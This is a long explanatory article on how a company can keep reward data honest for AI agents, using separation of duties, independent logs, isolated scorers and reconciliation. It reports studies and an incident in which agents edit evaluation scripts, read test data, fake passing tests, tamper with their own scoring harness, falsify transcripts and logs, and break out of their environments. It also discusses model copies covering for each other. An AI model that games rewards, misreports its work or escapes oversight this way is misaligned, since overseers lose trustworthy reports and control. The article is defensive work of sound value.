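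Both records also need a common identifier. In Zhao's example, an email's log entry has no identifier, and the server's log for that hour was lost. An auditor can conclude only that the company failed to keep the records that would show whether the email broke the policy. For reward data, the record of each payment and refund should include the renewal number and the amount, and the second writer needs few other personal details.

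### What Article 12 and the draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". According to Zhao, this applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I. An agent that handles subscription renewals would probably fall outside both groups. Zhao observes that even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them.

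Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, noted in June that both serve Article 12 and that neither was final. The European one comes from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. If the EU formally adopts it, products that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* requires an AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The framework defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is more than a hash chain can establish. But it defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct the system's operation from logs that the system itself generates. By Zhao's argument, such logs can't establish their own completeness. The draft's definition of an event would help with reward data because it includes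 an expected change that doesn't occur, so a company could log a customer's failure to renew.

ISO/IEC's international standard *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. It had reached the final-draft stage by late August 2026. Its stated scope doesn't mention a second, independent writer.

A separate IETF draft on identity for AI agents requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so a log could meet that minimum and still not show who received a refund. Zhao proposes that future guidance call for each deployment to have a named second writer for every class of important action, and for the two records to be compared routinely.

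## Separation of duties

Separation of duties is meant to ensure that no party can change both records, and that whoever compares them can change neither. If either restriction is missing, a second writer is of little use.

### Four duties and why accountants divide them

Accountants usually keep four duties apart: authorizing a transaction, holding the asset, recording the transaction, and reconciling the record with the asset. Suppose a support clerk at the renewals company approves refunds. If the clerk can also send the money, he can refund a friend who never bought anything. If he keeps the books too, he can enter the payment as an ordinary refund. A colleague who matched each refund to a purchase would still catch the fraud, unless the clerk did that job as well.

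The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets internal control standards for federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, which took effect with fiscal year 2026. The Green Book lists three duties to separate (authority, custody and accounting) and includes reconciliation among the other controls on transactions. The fourfold list is a common extension of those three. GAO keeps the Green Book in line with the framework of COSO, a committee of accounting and finance bodies whose guidance many private companies follow. That framework also treats the separation of duties as part of designing controls.

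The Green Book applies the same reasoning to computer systems. GAO wants no individual to control every critical stage of a process, and suggests having different people design, test and install a system, or separating those who process transactions from those who manage the databases. Changes to a system need authorization, documentation, testing and independent review. At the renewals company, an engineer who wanted to shorten the refund window from 30 days to 3 would therefore need approval from someone who hadn't written the change.

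Record-keeping becomes the most important duty to separate when the records determine reward. A dishonest cashier takes money and falsifies a record to hide the theft. The renewals agent has no use for the money, but its reward is calculated from the record, so it gains from the false entry alone. The company therefore has to protect the records, and the rules that turn them into reward, as carefully as a shop protects its cash. Custody of the money still matters, because an agent that can send refunds can send them by a route that nobody records.

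### Changing data only through certified procedures

Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, turned the accountants' practice into a model for computers. In their model, users can change protected data only by running approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Before a program is added to the list, someone has to certify that it always leaves valid data valid, and that person is not allowed to run it.

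For the renewals company, one such program might record refunds. It would accept a notice from the payment processor, check the processor's signature, add a row and write a log entry. The event collector's account could run it, but the security engineer who certified it could not. The agent would not be on the list. If the company never approves a program that deletes refunds, nobody can delete one through the system. A database administrator who can bypass the system could still delete one, so the company has to block or monitor that access too.

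In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri explain why Clark and Wilson wanted both certified programs and separate people. The programs keep the data internally consistent, but they can't ensure that it matches the world, because a computer usually can't observe whether, say, a delivery arrived. Clark and Wilson therefore split each operation among several people. If one employee orders goods, another confirms their arrival and a third authorizes payment, then paying for goods that never came takes more than one false statement.

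### A rule for k people

Li and colleagues state such requirements formally. Suppose a sensitive task needs a set of permissions $P = \{p_1, \dots, p_n\}$, and the company wants it to take at least $k$ users, where $1 < k \le n$. Write $\text{perms}(u)$ for the permissions of user $u$. The system is safe if, for every choice of $k-1$ users,

$$\text{perms}(u_1) \cup \dots \cup \text{perms}(u_{k-1}) \not\supseteq P.$$

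The rule requires that no group of fewer than $k$ people hold every permission the task needs. In their example, $k$ is three and buying goods takes four permissions: to order, to record the invoice, to confirm delivery and to authorize payment. Alice can confirm deliveries and authorize payments, Bob can order and record invoices, and Carl can only order. Nobody holds more than two permissions, but Alice and Bob together hold all four, so this assignment violates the rule.

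Checking such a rule can be hard. Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty comes from the number of groups of accounts to check. With 200 user accounts, a two-person rule requires 200 checks, one per account. A three-person rule requires 19,900, one per pair, and a five-person rule requires about 65 million, one per group of four. For a fixed small $k$, the work stays manageable even with many users, so the renewals company could easily check its two-person rules every night.

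Instead of checking permissions directly, many companies group them into roles, such as "finance" or "engineering", and forbid anyone to hold certain roles together. A computer can quickly confirm that nobody breaks these bans, but checking whether they achieve the intended separation is another coNP-complete problem, even when the bans cover only pairs of roles and the aim is a two-person rule. Li and colleagues point to existing solvers that often work well in practice. The most common failure is probably a single role, such as "database administrator", that contains every permission in $P$. No ban on combining roles stops someone with that role from acting alone.

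Two other gaps matter for agents. First, a check of current permissions can miss conflicts that develop over time. In another of the paper's examples, Bob places an order, loses the permission to order, gains the permission to pay, and then pays for his own order. He passes every check because he never holds both permissions at once. Second, some systems bar users from using two roles in the same session, but a user can switch to the second role in a new session. This restriction would barely constrain a renewals agent that runs 1,000 sessions a day.

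A history of each task closes both gaps. For every training run, the company records who changed the reward code, who approved the change and who started the run, and it blocks any step that would give one person two of these roles. Two engineers can then swap roles from one run to the next, which suits a small team. When even that isn't practical, GAO requires managers to design alternative controls. A start-up with a single engineer might have an outside accountant check a random sample of rewards against bank statements.

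### Who may do what in the renewals pipeline

The formula protects only the set of permissions it includes. The renewals company has six rights to allocate: writing events, setting attribution rules, changing reward code, starting training, holding log keys and reconciling. A single two-person rule covering all six would still let one employee hold five of them, and writing events and reconciling are enough to commit a falsification and conceal it. The company should instead write a separate rule for each pair of rights that would let one party do both.

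| Right | Who holds it | Keep apart from | What one party with both could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write payment and refund events | Event collector, from the processor's notices | Reconciling | Post 200 false payments and report that the totals match |
| Set attribution rules | Data analysts, with approval from finance | Reconciling | Credit the agent with renewals it had no part in and approve the result |
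| Change reward code | Reward engineers, after independent review | Starting training | Shorten the refund window, train on the result and restore the code |
| Start training | Training operators | Reconciling | Pass a doubtful batch to meet a release date |
| Hold log keys | Security staff | Writing events | Rewrite stored entries and sign them again |
| Reconcile | Outside accountant | Every other right | Overlook a falsification of their own |

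The renewals agent holds none of these rights. It can still do its job, because it can ask the billing system to charge a card or ask a gateway to send a refund, and other programs decide whether to act and what to record. (A coding agent is harder to confine, because its own code has to run before anyone can score it.)

The company must also count the rights an agent can obtain indirectly. Let $C(a)$ be the set of accounts whose passwords, keys or tokens the agent $a$ can reach, including those it can reach through other accounts. Its effective permissions are

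$$\text{eff}(a) = \text{perms}(a) \cup \bigcup_{c \in C(a)} \text{perms}(c).$$

Suppose the agent is allowed to read a settings file that contains a token for the deployment tool, and the deployment tool can install new reward code. The company's permission list shows no link between the agent and the reward code, but the agent can use the token to change that code. An agent that reads files and runs commands for its work may come across such tokens without looking for them. The company should therefore check every rule in the table against effective permissions, which include any access the agent can gain through credentials it can read.

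The same applies to whoever can grant permissions. An administrator who can give any account any right effectively holds all six, so a grant should need a second person's approval. GAO also tells managers to update access promptly when employees change jobs or leave. An agent's access also needs prompt updating when the company retires the agent or gives it new work.

### What detected frauds show

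The largest body of evidence comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analyses 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own employers, which ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigators named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%.

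These shares don't show how often companies with good controls suffer fraud, because the survey includes only companies where somebody detected a fraud. ACFE acknowledges that the data don't represent all occupational fraud. Colluders who conceal each other's work well may never be investigated, so the true share of frauds involving collusion could be higher than the survey suggests.

Even among detected cases, collusion is common, and the frauds that involve it are larger:

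| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that people working together are better able to get past controls. That seems plausible, but large frauds may also need more people. Outsiders often take part too. The median loss was $372,000 when the accomplice was a customer and $200,000 when it was another employee. The renewals company should consider this when it relies on outside records, because an outsider is independent only while it gains nothing from a false entry.

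Almost half of the cases thus involved cooperation that separation of duties can't rule out. According to GAO's Green Book, separation reduces the risk of management override but can't absolutely prevent it, because two or more employees may act together. Surprise audits offer some protection against both override and collusion. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months at organizations that used them, compared with 16 months elsewhere, though organizations with surprise audits may also be better run in other ways.

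### Barings and Société Générale

The London merchant bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, who ran its futures trading in Singapore, lost more than £800 million. Leeson also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades, and this lack of separation let him move losing trades into an error account numbered 88888 and falsify records to hide the account's size. Internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that the bank take the settlement work away from him, but it hadn't done so by the time he fled.

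In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced a loss of €4.9 billion despite having separated duties. Jérôme Kerviel, the trader who built up the loss-making positions, had no authority over the departments that checked his trades, but he had previously worked in such a department and knew how the checks worked. He entered fictitious trades that appeared to offset his risk and cancelled them before anyone was due to confirm them. When control staff asked questions, he answered with explanations and sometimes forged emails. They raised more than 70 alerts but did not pursue them far enough to uncover the positions. Kerviel has always maintained that his superiors knew. In 2016 a French appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of the bank's own failings.

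The table of permissions would have stopped Leeson, at least in principle, but not Kerviel. Kerviel's case suggests two more precautions for reward data. Whoever reconciles the records shouldn't accept the agent's explanation of a difference without outside evidence, since a language model can produce a convincing explanation for almost anything. The company should also limit what the agent can learn about the checks. If the agent can read the reconciliation script, or the same model helped write it, the agent may know which differences the script ignores.

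### When the second person shares the gain

Many organizations rely on the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to take part in a decision. Laboratory evidence for it is mixed. In one bribery game, corrupt behaviour increased when people had to decide in teams. Team members' messages suggest this happened because arguments for making more money dominated the discussion and crowded out concern for others.

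Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one*, tested whether involving a second person reduces bribery among the people offering bribes. The second person made no difference when participants played only once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

In both experiments, people made a joint decision about a bribe in an artificial game. Neither tested an accountant who compares two lists and earns the same fee whatever the result, so they are weak evidence against separating duties. They are better evidence against relying on two approvals from people who share an incentive. If the company asks two members of the sales team to approve each change to the refund rules, and both earn more when the agent's success rate rises, the second approval may add very little protection.

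### Copies of one model

Companies increasingly give AI agents work that separate employees used to do. Suppose the renewals company uses three agents: one renews subscriptions, one handles refunds and one reconciles the month's payments. If all three run on the same model, they probably don't count as three parties, even though each has its own account and instructions and appears as a separate user on the permission list.

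They may share errors. Say a reviewer overlooks a false record with probability $m$, and a second reviewer of the same quality checks the same record. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both overlook it is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1 - m).$$

With $m = 0.1$ and 40 falsified refunds, one reviewer misses four on average. Adding a second reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's reduces that to 0.4. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 2.2, and at a correlation of 1 it misses four, the same as a single reviewer. If the renewals agent has found a form of entry that fools one copy of the model, the same form will probably fool another copy.

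Recent research on language models as graders gives reasons to expect some correlation. Models often give higher ratings to answers that resemble their own, and different models frequently make the same mistakes, even models from different companies. Most of this evidence comes from models grading written text or answers to questions, so it doesn't establish what $\rho$ would be for payment records. The renewals company would have to measure that by planting false entries and seeing which reviewers catch them.

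Copies of a model may also share inclinations. Two employees who plan a fraud have to find each other, and either may refuse or report the other. ACFE found that tips exposed 43% of the frauds in its survey, and that more than half of the tips came from employees. But if training has made a model likely to let a missing refund pass, every copy made from those weights has the same tendency, and each can act on it without exchanging a message. This argument is based on how training works, and doesn't show that any deployed agents have covered for each other in this way.

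If the company trained the reviewing agent to finish each month's reconciliation with few unexplained differences, that agent would get more reward for explaining differences away than for reporting them. Both agents would then benefit from the same false records, even if they ran on different models.

The k-person rule can take account of this. The company treats all copies of a model as a single user, whose permissions are the combined permissions of every copy:

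$$\text{perms}(M) = \bigcup_{a \,\in\, \text{copies of } M} \text{eff}(a).$$

In the example, one user can send refunds and reconcile payments, so a two-person rule over those rights fails. Applying the same test to differently trained versions of one base model would be prudent, because they may still share many weaknesses.

A copy with fresh instructions and no stake in the result may still catch honest mistakes, such as a refund matched to the wrong renewal, but the company shouldn't count it as the second party. A model from another company is a better choice, though its mistakes may overlap too. For payment records, the best choice is probably a matching script, like the one Dai and colleagues used, with an outside accountant to investigate any mismatches. The agent can't persuade a script, and training the agent further doesn't change the script.

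### Staff who gain from a high number

Some people with legitimate authority over the pipeline also have a reason to want the agent to look successful. A product manager may earn a bonus if the success rate reaches 0.78, while accurate records put it at 0.76. Suppose half of each day's 40 refunds carry the code "changed mind". If the manager has refunds with that code no longer counted as failures, the day's successes rise from 760 to 780 and the rate reaches 0.78. No record is false, and the change may even have a reasonable justification.

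The agent then trains on the altered rule. A refund coded "changed mind" no longer lowers its reward, so training will favour whatever leads unhappy customers to give that reason. The manager wanted a better number for one quarter, but the model may keep this behaviour long after someone corrects the table. This can happen without the agent having access to the reward code or anyone conspiring with it. The agent might even prompt the change, if its reports to staff recommend excluding refunds with that reason.

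Fraud by senior people, who can override controls, is especially costly. In ACFE's survey, owners and executives committed 16% of the frauds, with a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Their frauds also took longer to detect, a median of 23 months compared with 8. Their authority to bypass checks explains only part of the difference, because senior people also usually control more money.

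The company can't remove this authority entirely, because it needs it for emergencies. If the payment processor changes its refund codes overnight, somebody has to update the table before the next reward calculation. But the company can prevent anyone whose pay depends on the success rate from approving such a change alone. Each override should name the person who asked for it and an approver outside that person's department, give a reason, and expire on a set date. Neither person should be able to edit the log of overrides, and the outside accountant should see every entry before the model trains on the affected records.

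Staff also need a way to object. The data analyst told to exclude a refund code may report to the manager who wants it excluded. GAO expects organizations to provide separate reporting lines, such as whistleblower hotlines, for when the usual line is compromised, and to tell employees how those lines work and how they protect confidentiality. At the renewals company, such a line should lead to someone who can delay a training run and whose bonus doesn't depend on the run's result.

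## Keeping the scorer out of the agent's environment

Permissions can keep the renewals agent away from its reward code because the reward job only reads rows and never runs anything the agent wrote. Coding agents are harder to separate from their scorers because the scorer usually runs the agent's program to check whether it works, and a running program can do whatever its environment allows. If the tests, the expected answers and the file holding the score are on the same machine, the program may be able to read or change them, even after the agent has finished.

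Suppose the renewals company has a second agent that maintains its billing software and earns a reward of 1 when all the tests pass. This agent can't write reward records. It submits new code, and a test machine runs the code with the tests and reports the result to the reward job. If the new code makes the test program report a pass even when tests fail, the reward job receives a false entry from an authorized sender, which breaks no rule about who may write which record.

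### Locking the evaluator, the data or both

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) studied agents that build machine-learning models. In each trial, an agent gets a fresh folder with data, a training script and an evaluation script that scores the model on held-out test data. The agent edits the files to raise the score. It can do this without improving the model, either by changing the evaluation script or by letting the training script read the test data.

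Atinafu and Cohen compared four sets of restrictions. "Locked" means the score comes from a clean copy of the evaluation code outside the agent's folder. They wrote the scripted attacks in the table to try both methods, and the last column covers agents they asked only to improve the score.

| Restrictions | Scripted changes to the score that worked | Scripted reads of test data that worked | Ordinary episodes compromised |
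| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (editable evaluator) | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Locked evaluator | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Blocked data access | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The experiment used three tasks and two small open models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen. Each combination of model and restrictions had 120 scripted episodes, 120 control episodes in which the agent changed nothing, and 240 ordinary episodes, for a total of 3,840 across all combinations.

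Each restriction stopped one method and had no effect on the other. A company that only locks its evaluator still leaves the test data open. The ordinary agents never tried to read that data during training, but they tried to change the scoring in half of their episodes. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The rate was 50% for both models, and each model ran in two agent designs, so perhaps one design edited the script in nearly every episode and the other in almost none. The models are also small and old by the standards of 2026. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a current agent would interfere, although the results for the restrictions depend much less on the model.

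Both restrictions together added about 2% to the median running time of the control episodes. With ordinary agents, locking the evaluator added 25% to 31%, because those agents ran the evaluation more often and each run triggered more checks. Blocking data access alone added only a few per cent.

### When two scores disagree

The benchmark records both the score from the agent's folder and a reference score computed by separate code. Without the reference score, a reader couldn't tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a doctored evaluation script.

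A mismatch between the two scores doesn't prove tampering. With no restrictions in place, the scores disagreed in 11 of the 240 control episodes, where the agent had changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen mention errors in the test labels and slight differences between copies of a dataset as possible causes. They label such cases inconclusive, and report a compromise only if the evaluation script's hash has changed or a log shows that the training script read test data. At this rate, a company that treated every mismatch as tampering would wrongly flag about 46 of every 1,000 runs without tampering.

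Matching scores from the agent's copy of the scoring script and the reference copy don't prove that the result is honest. A model trained on the test answers gets a high score that both scripts calculate correctly. The comparison also needs a reference that the agent can't edit. When the evaluator isn't locked, the reference code is in the agent's folder too, so an agent could change both copies to produce the same score.

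When the evaluator is locked, the benchmark replaces the agent's reported score with the reference score, so monitors can no longer compare the two. A company that locks the evaluator should also keep the score the agent reported, since a large gap may be worth investigating even when it doesn't affect the reward.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested restrictions of this kind on 13 more capable models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The grader runs outside the agent's environment and recomputes the answers on hidden data, but in the ordinary set-up some grading material was still within the agent's reach, as it is in several public benchmarks. Agents exploited such weaknesses in 6.5% of runs. After Thaman removed unnecessary files, protected the paths used for grading and checked each step, the rate fell to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (83.2% before and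 82.8% after). One model had copied precomputed answers from the grader's files, and after those files were removed, it solved the task honestly.

These rates come from fixed rules applied to activity logs, so they exclude any exploit the rules don't describe. They also rose for nearly all the models when the honest solution became harder and the shortcuts stayed the same. A company shouldn't assume that an agent which behaved well on easy tasks will also behave well on hard ones.

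### Running the code in one place and judging it in another

A clean copy of the tests can still give a false result if it runs beside the agent's program. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, address this with SplitBench, a framework that separates running the tests from judging the results. It works in five steps:

1. **Capture the work.** When the agent stops, SplitBench compares the files in a declared part of its workspace with the originals and copies the ones that changed. Programs that were still running stay behind, as do changes anywhere else on the machine.
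2. **Rebuild it.** SplitBench adds the copied files to a clean copy of the original environment.
3. **Run it.** For each test, or group of tests that belong together, SplitBench starts a fresh environment with no network access. A small program called the adapter feeds in the inputs and returns whatever the agent's code produces.
4. **Check the form of the output.** SplitBench rejects anything that is too large or departs from a strict format.
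5. **Judge it.** A separate component, the Oracle, compares the output with the expected answers and decides whether the agent passes.

One of their tasks asks an agent to extend a small programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which takes every second letter, gives "ace". The test environment receives the expression but not the answer, and the Oracle checks whether the agent's code returns "ace". Falsely reporting that every test passed has no effect, because the Oracle checks only the returned values. To pass, the code must return the right value for an input it first sees during the test, which amounts to solving the task if the tests are thorough.

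Houlamy and colleagues assume that the agent's code has taken over the whole test environment, including the adapter. The design needs to keep secret only the hidden test data, which includes the expected answers, and a random seed for tests with random inputs. The rest of the grading code can be public.

They group the known ways of interfering with a score into six classes:

| Kind of interference | How SplitBench deals with it |
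| --- | --- |
| Obtaining the expected answers | Only the Oracle holds them |
| Reporting a false result | The Oracle compares values and ignores claims of success |
| Changing the tests or the tools they need | Testing starts from a clean copy of the original environment |
| Carrying something over between tests | Each test or group gets a new environment |
| Sending output that could break the scorer | The Oracle works under limits on size, time and memory |
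| Misusing permitted network access | The agent can reach only listed sites, but SplitBench can't control what it does there |

SplitBench counts a test as failed if the agent's code crashes, runs out of time or returns nonsense. If SplitBench's own infrastructure fails, the attempt gets no verdict and never counts as a pass. SplitBench stores the output from every test, so an operator can recompute a verdict later. A company that trains on these verdicts could put the stored outputs in its tamper-evident log and recheck the rewards before using them.

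### How well SplitBench held up

Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert two public coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, for SplitBench. The agents converted 180 of 202 tasks, at a median cost of about $10 each. Of the 22 failures, 14 occurred because SplitBench's design doesn't support certain tasks, such as those that need a running service, special system privileges or a speed target. The other eight had causes such as task size or a reference solution that failed its own tests. A second agent reviewed each conversion and sent back 173 of the 180 for changes, including 67 with at least one security problem, so using the conversions without review would have been unsafe.

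SplitBench checked whether the converted tasks were still graded the same way by running both the original grader and its own on attempts by two models. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader used and SplitBench replaced. In five, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In the last, the program's result depended on timing. The 98.7% leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of an error in two conversions. Counting them as disagreements would lower the figure to 98.2%.

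Agreement with the original grader shows that the conversion was faithful, but not that the new grader grades correctly. If a test is too lenient, both graders will pass the same bad work.

During conversion, the agents wrote 429 attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none, but Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only if it rejected all its attacks, so their admission rule guaranteed the zero. The 230 is more informative because it shows how exposed the original graders were.

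A separate campaign provides a better test. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to obtain a pass on each task without solving it, once with a general description of SplitBench and once with the task's grading code as well. It never had the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped some attempts, and Houlamy and colleagues left those out:

| | General description only | Grading code too |
| --- | --- | --- |
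| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed by faking the required feature | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |

They attribute none of the 64 passes to a flaw in SplitBench. Most of the passes exploited tests that were already too lenient. For example, one test checked only that the correct number appeared somewhere in a file, so a file listing millions of numbers passed. In the three faked cases, the code returned what the tests expected without implementing the feature. The Oracle can't detect this because it receives only the values, not information about how the code produced them.

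SplitBench makes an exception to the rule of judging only by value in 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions. For regression tests, which check that existing features still work, it accepts the test program's own report. The agent's code could forge that report. The code would still have to return correct values for the new feature, but the agent could earn a reward while hiding damage to existing features.

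Houlamy and colleagues told the attacker not to try to escape its environment or attack the network controls, so their campaign provides little evidence about whether those barriers would hold. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had broken out of their environment.

The attacker also had only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge. In training, an agent may attempt the same task many times, and each reward tells it something about what works. If an agent has a probability $q$ of stumbling on a shortcut in one attempt, the chance that it finds the shortcut at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

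$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $n = 500$, that is 99.3%. Once the shortcut has earned a reward, training makes it more likely to recur. The campaign found lenient tests in 34 of the 180 tasks, so a company that trained on all 180 would probably reward some false successes even with a perfectly isolated scorer. To avoid this, it would have to repair or remove the lenient tests before training.

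### Scorers that read the agent's work

A scorer that also examines the code and the transcript of the agent's work could catch some of the faked features. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model this way to grade 60 software tasks. The model receives the test output as evidence and judges each attempt against a list of criteria, including whether the agent described its work truthfully.

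That grader runs in the agent's own container after the agent has finished. To protect it, Heiner and colleagues copy in the criteria only at that point, stop any programs the agent left running, verify the grader's hash and take the grade directly from its output. This protection is weaker than SplitBench's separation because it works only if the list of safeguards is complete, and they report no attacks on it. In return, their grader can judge things that SplitBench's comparison of values can't, such as whether the agent warned the user about a risk.

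When a grader reads transcripts, it also matters who could have changed them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined and altered logs they could reach, but the investigators found no sign that the agents had later changed the source transcripts. SplitBench keeps its own record of every request to the model and treats the agent's transcript as untrusted. Houlamy and colleagues suggest that people review both the record and the transcript, but that no monitor should change the verdict automatically, since an agent could write its transcript to mislead the monitor.

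### Agents that may edit their own software

All these designs depend on a boundary between what the agent may change and what scores it. Some experimental systems remove much of that boundary on purpose. A self-improving agent rewrites its harness, the software that runs it, over many rounds. In each round, the system proposes a change, scores the new version on some tasks and decides which version to keep. If the harness includes the code for scoring, choosing versions or recording results, the agent can edit that code too.

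Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched published records from five systems for edits that made a version appear better without improving it, or that broke another condition of a sound test, such as including every required task. In their opening example, two lines in a long and mostly harmless edit replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the system saves it.

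They used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, as the auditor and traced which suspicious edits remained in the ancestry of the best agent:

| System | Rounds with at least one suspicious edit | Average number in the final best agent's ancestry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADAS | 84.6% | Records too incomplete to trace |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

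(ScientistOne doesn't rewrite its own harness, but its agents can change the workspace and shared settings they work with.)

The percentages are based on the auditor's findings, which nobody has verified one by one. In a test with planted edits, Luna found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. False alarms add up when a round contains many edits. Luna would flag a round of ten harmless edits 48% of the time if each had an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm. The real false-alarm rate could be lower, because the researchers designed the harmless edits to resemble bad ones. The results are therefore better evidence that the problem occurs in several systems than of how often it occurs. They also don't measure intent, which Wang and colleagues deliberately left out of their definitions.

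For reward data, the persistence of these edits matters more than the percentages. An edit to the scoring code can affect every later round, including which version survives, whereas a coding agent that fakes one test result corrupts only one reward. In HyperAgents and DGM, suspicious edits from the first ten rounds were still present in final agents after 80 to 100 rounds. The selection step may also favour a version that inflates its own score over versions that don't.

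A company can let an agent improve its tools and prompts, but the code that scores versions, stores the results and picks the winner should run outside the harness the agent can edit, as the locked evaluator does in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment. The agent can still propose a better test, but somebody else should approve it and rescore the earlier versions with it to keep the comparison fair.

### What a sale allows

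The renewals company can apply part of this design. It can't rerun a sale, but it can use a clean machine and an approved copy of the reward code when it rebuilds its reward table from the locked notices before training. If somebody had shortened the refund window in the working copy of the code, the rebuilt rewards would differ from the ones that copy produced.

As with the two scores in *RewardHackingAgents*, a difference wouldn't prove tampering, because a refund notice that arrived between the two calculations would also cause one. Before it suspects the agent, the company should check whether the reward code's hash has changed and whether both calculations used the same notices.

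SplitBench's treatment of missing evidence is harder to copy. When a coding agent's program returns nothing, the test fails, so the agent can't gain by suppressing the output. But the renewals rule counts a missing refund notice as a success. The company could reduce this problem by withholding rewards until the payment processor states that its refund list for the period is complete.

The Oracle has no equivalent in sales. In the coding task, the expected answer, "ace", was written down before the agent started work, and the agent's code could be rerun on the same input. Nobody knows in advance whether a customer will renew, and the company can't repeat the conversation in a fresh environment because the customer would remember the first one. Houlamy and colleagues exclude tasks that need a trusted record of effects outside the program's output, and a sale is almost entirely such an effect.

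The company therefore has to rely on outside records of the one time the customer decided. Unlike an answer key, those records are created after the agent acts and partly because of what it did, so the company can't use them to detect reward gaming.

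## Reconciliation against independent records

Outside records of a sale protect reward data only if somebody compares them with the reward table. Accountants call this reconciliation, which means comparing two separately kept records of the same events and explaining every difference. The usual methods come from handling cash and purchases, and the renewals company can adapt them with a fairly simple script.

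### From the bank balance to a single payment

A bank reconciliation explains why the cash balance in a company's books differs from the one on its bank statement. The accountant adjusts each balance for whatever that record lacks:

| | Company's books | Bank statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance on 31 August | $500,220 | $411,680 |
| Processor's payout, sent but not yet at the bank | | +$88,320 |
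| Bank fee missing from the books | −$100 | |
| Refund missing from the books | −$120 | |
| Adjusted balance | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The adjusted balances agree, but only because the accountant found a $120 refund that was missing from the books. Suppose this is the unlogged refund for R-0417, which the agent sent through the old payment account. The bank still recorded it, because the money came out of the company's account.

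Matching balances don't prove that every entry is right. If the company had also failed to record a $120 payment from another customer, the two errors would have cancelled out and nobody would have looked for the refund. The company therefore needs to match individual items, and a bank statement is too coarse for that because it shows a whole day's payout as one deposit. If the processor charges $3.60 per payment, 800 payments and 40 refunds produce a deposit of

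$$800 \times 120 - 40 \times 120 - 800 \times 3.60 = 88{,}320 \text{ dollars}.$$

The processor's settlement file lists the items behind each payout, so the company can trace a reward to a payment, the payment to a payout, and the payout to a deposit. If an agent added 200 invented payments to a copy of the file, the expected payout would exceed the bank deposit by $23,280.

### The three-way match

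Companies that buy goods often use a stricter check before they pay a supplier. A clerk compares the order, the receipt (the warehouse's note of what arrived) and the supplier's invoice. If the company ordered 100 chairs, received 90 and got an invoice for 100, the clerk holds back payment for the missing ten. Without the warehouse's note, the order and the invoice would have agreed. A renewal has similar records:

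| In purchasing | For a renewal | Who or what writes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order | The customer's acceptance on the company's website | Web server |
| Receipt | An extended subscription, and sign-ins under the new plan | Product servers |
| Invoice | A $120 payment in the settlement file | Payment processor |

A payment alone doesn't prove that the customer agreed to it, because the agent can ask the billing system to charge a card. If the agent requests a charge for a customer who said no, the settlement file will list a genuine payment, and the agent will earn a reward of 1 unless the customer notices and gets a refund within 30 days. But the web server will have no record of that customer's acceptance. The acceptance must come from a page that the customer opens, because a line in the agent's transcript is only the agent's claim.

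Account activity is weaker evidence. Many people pay for software they rarely open, so a lack of sign-ins justifies contacting the customer but not canceling the reward. An agent that can sign in on a customer's behalf could also fake the activity. The company's own servers write both the acceptance and activity records, so the settlement file is the only one of the three that comes from outside the company.

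### Explaining the differences

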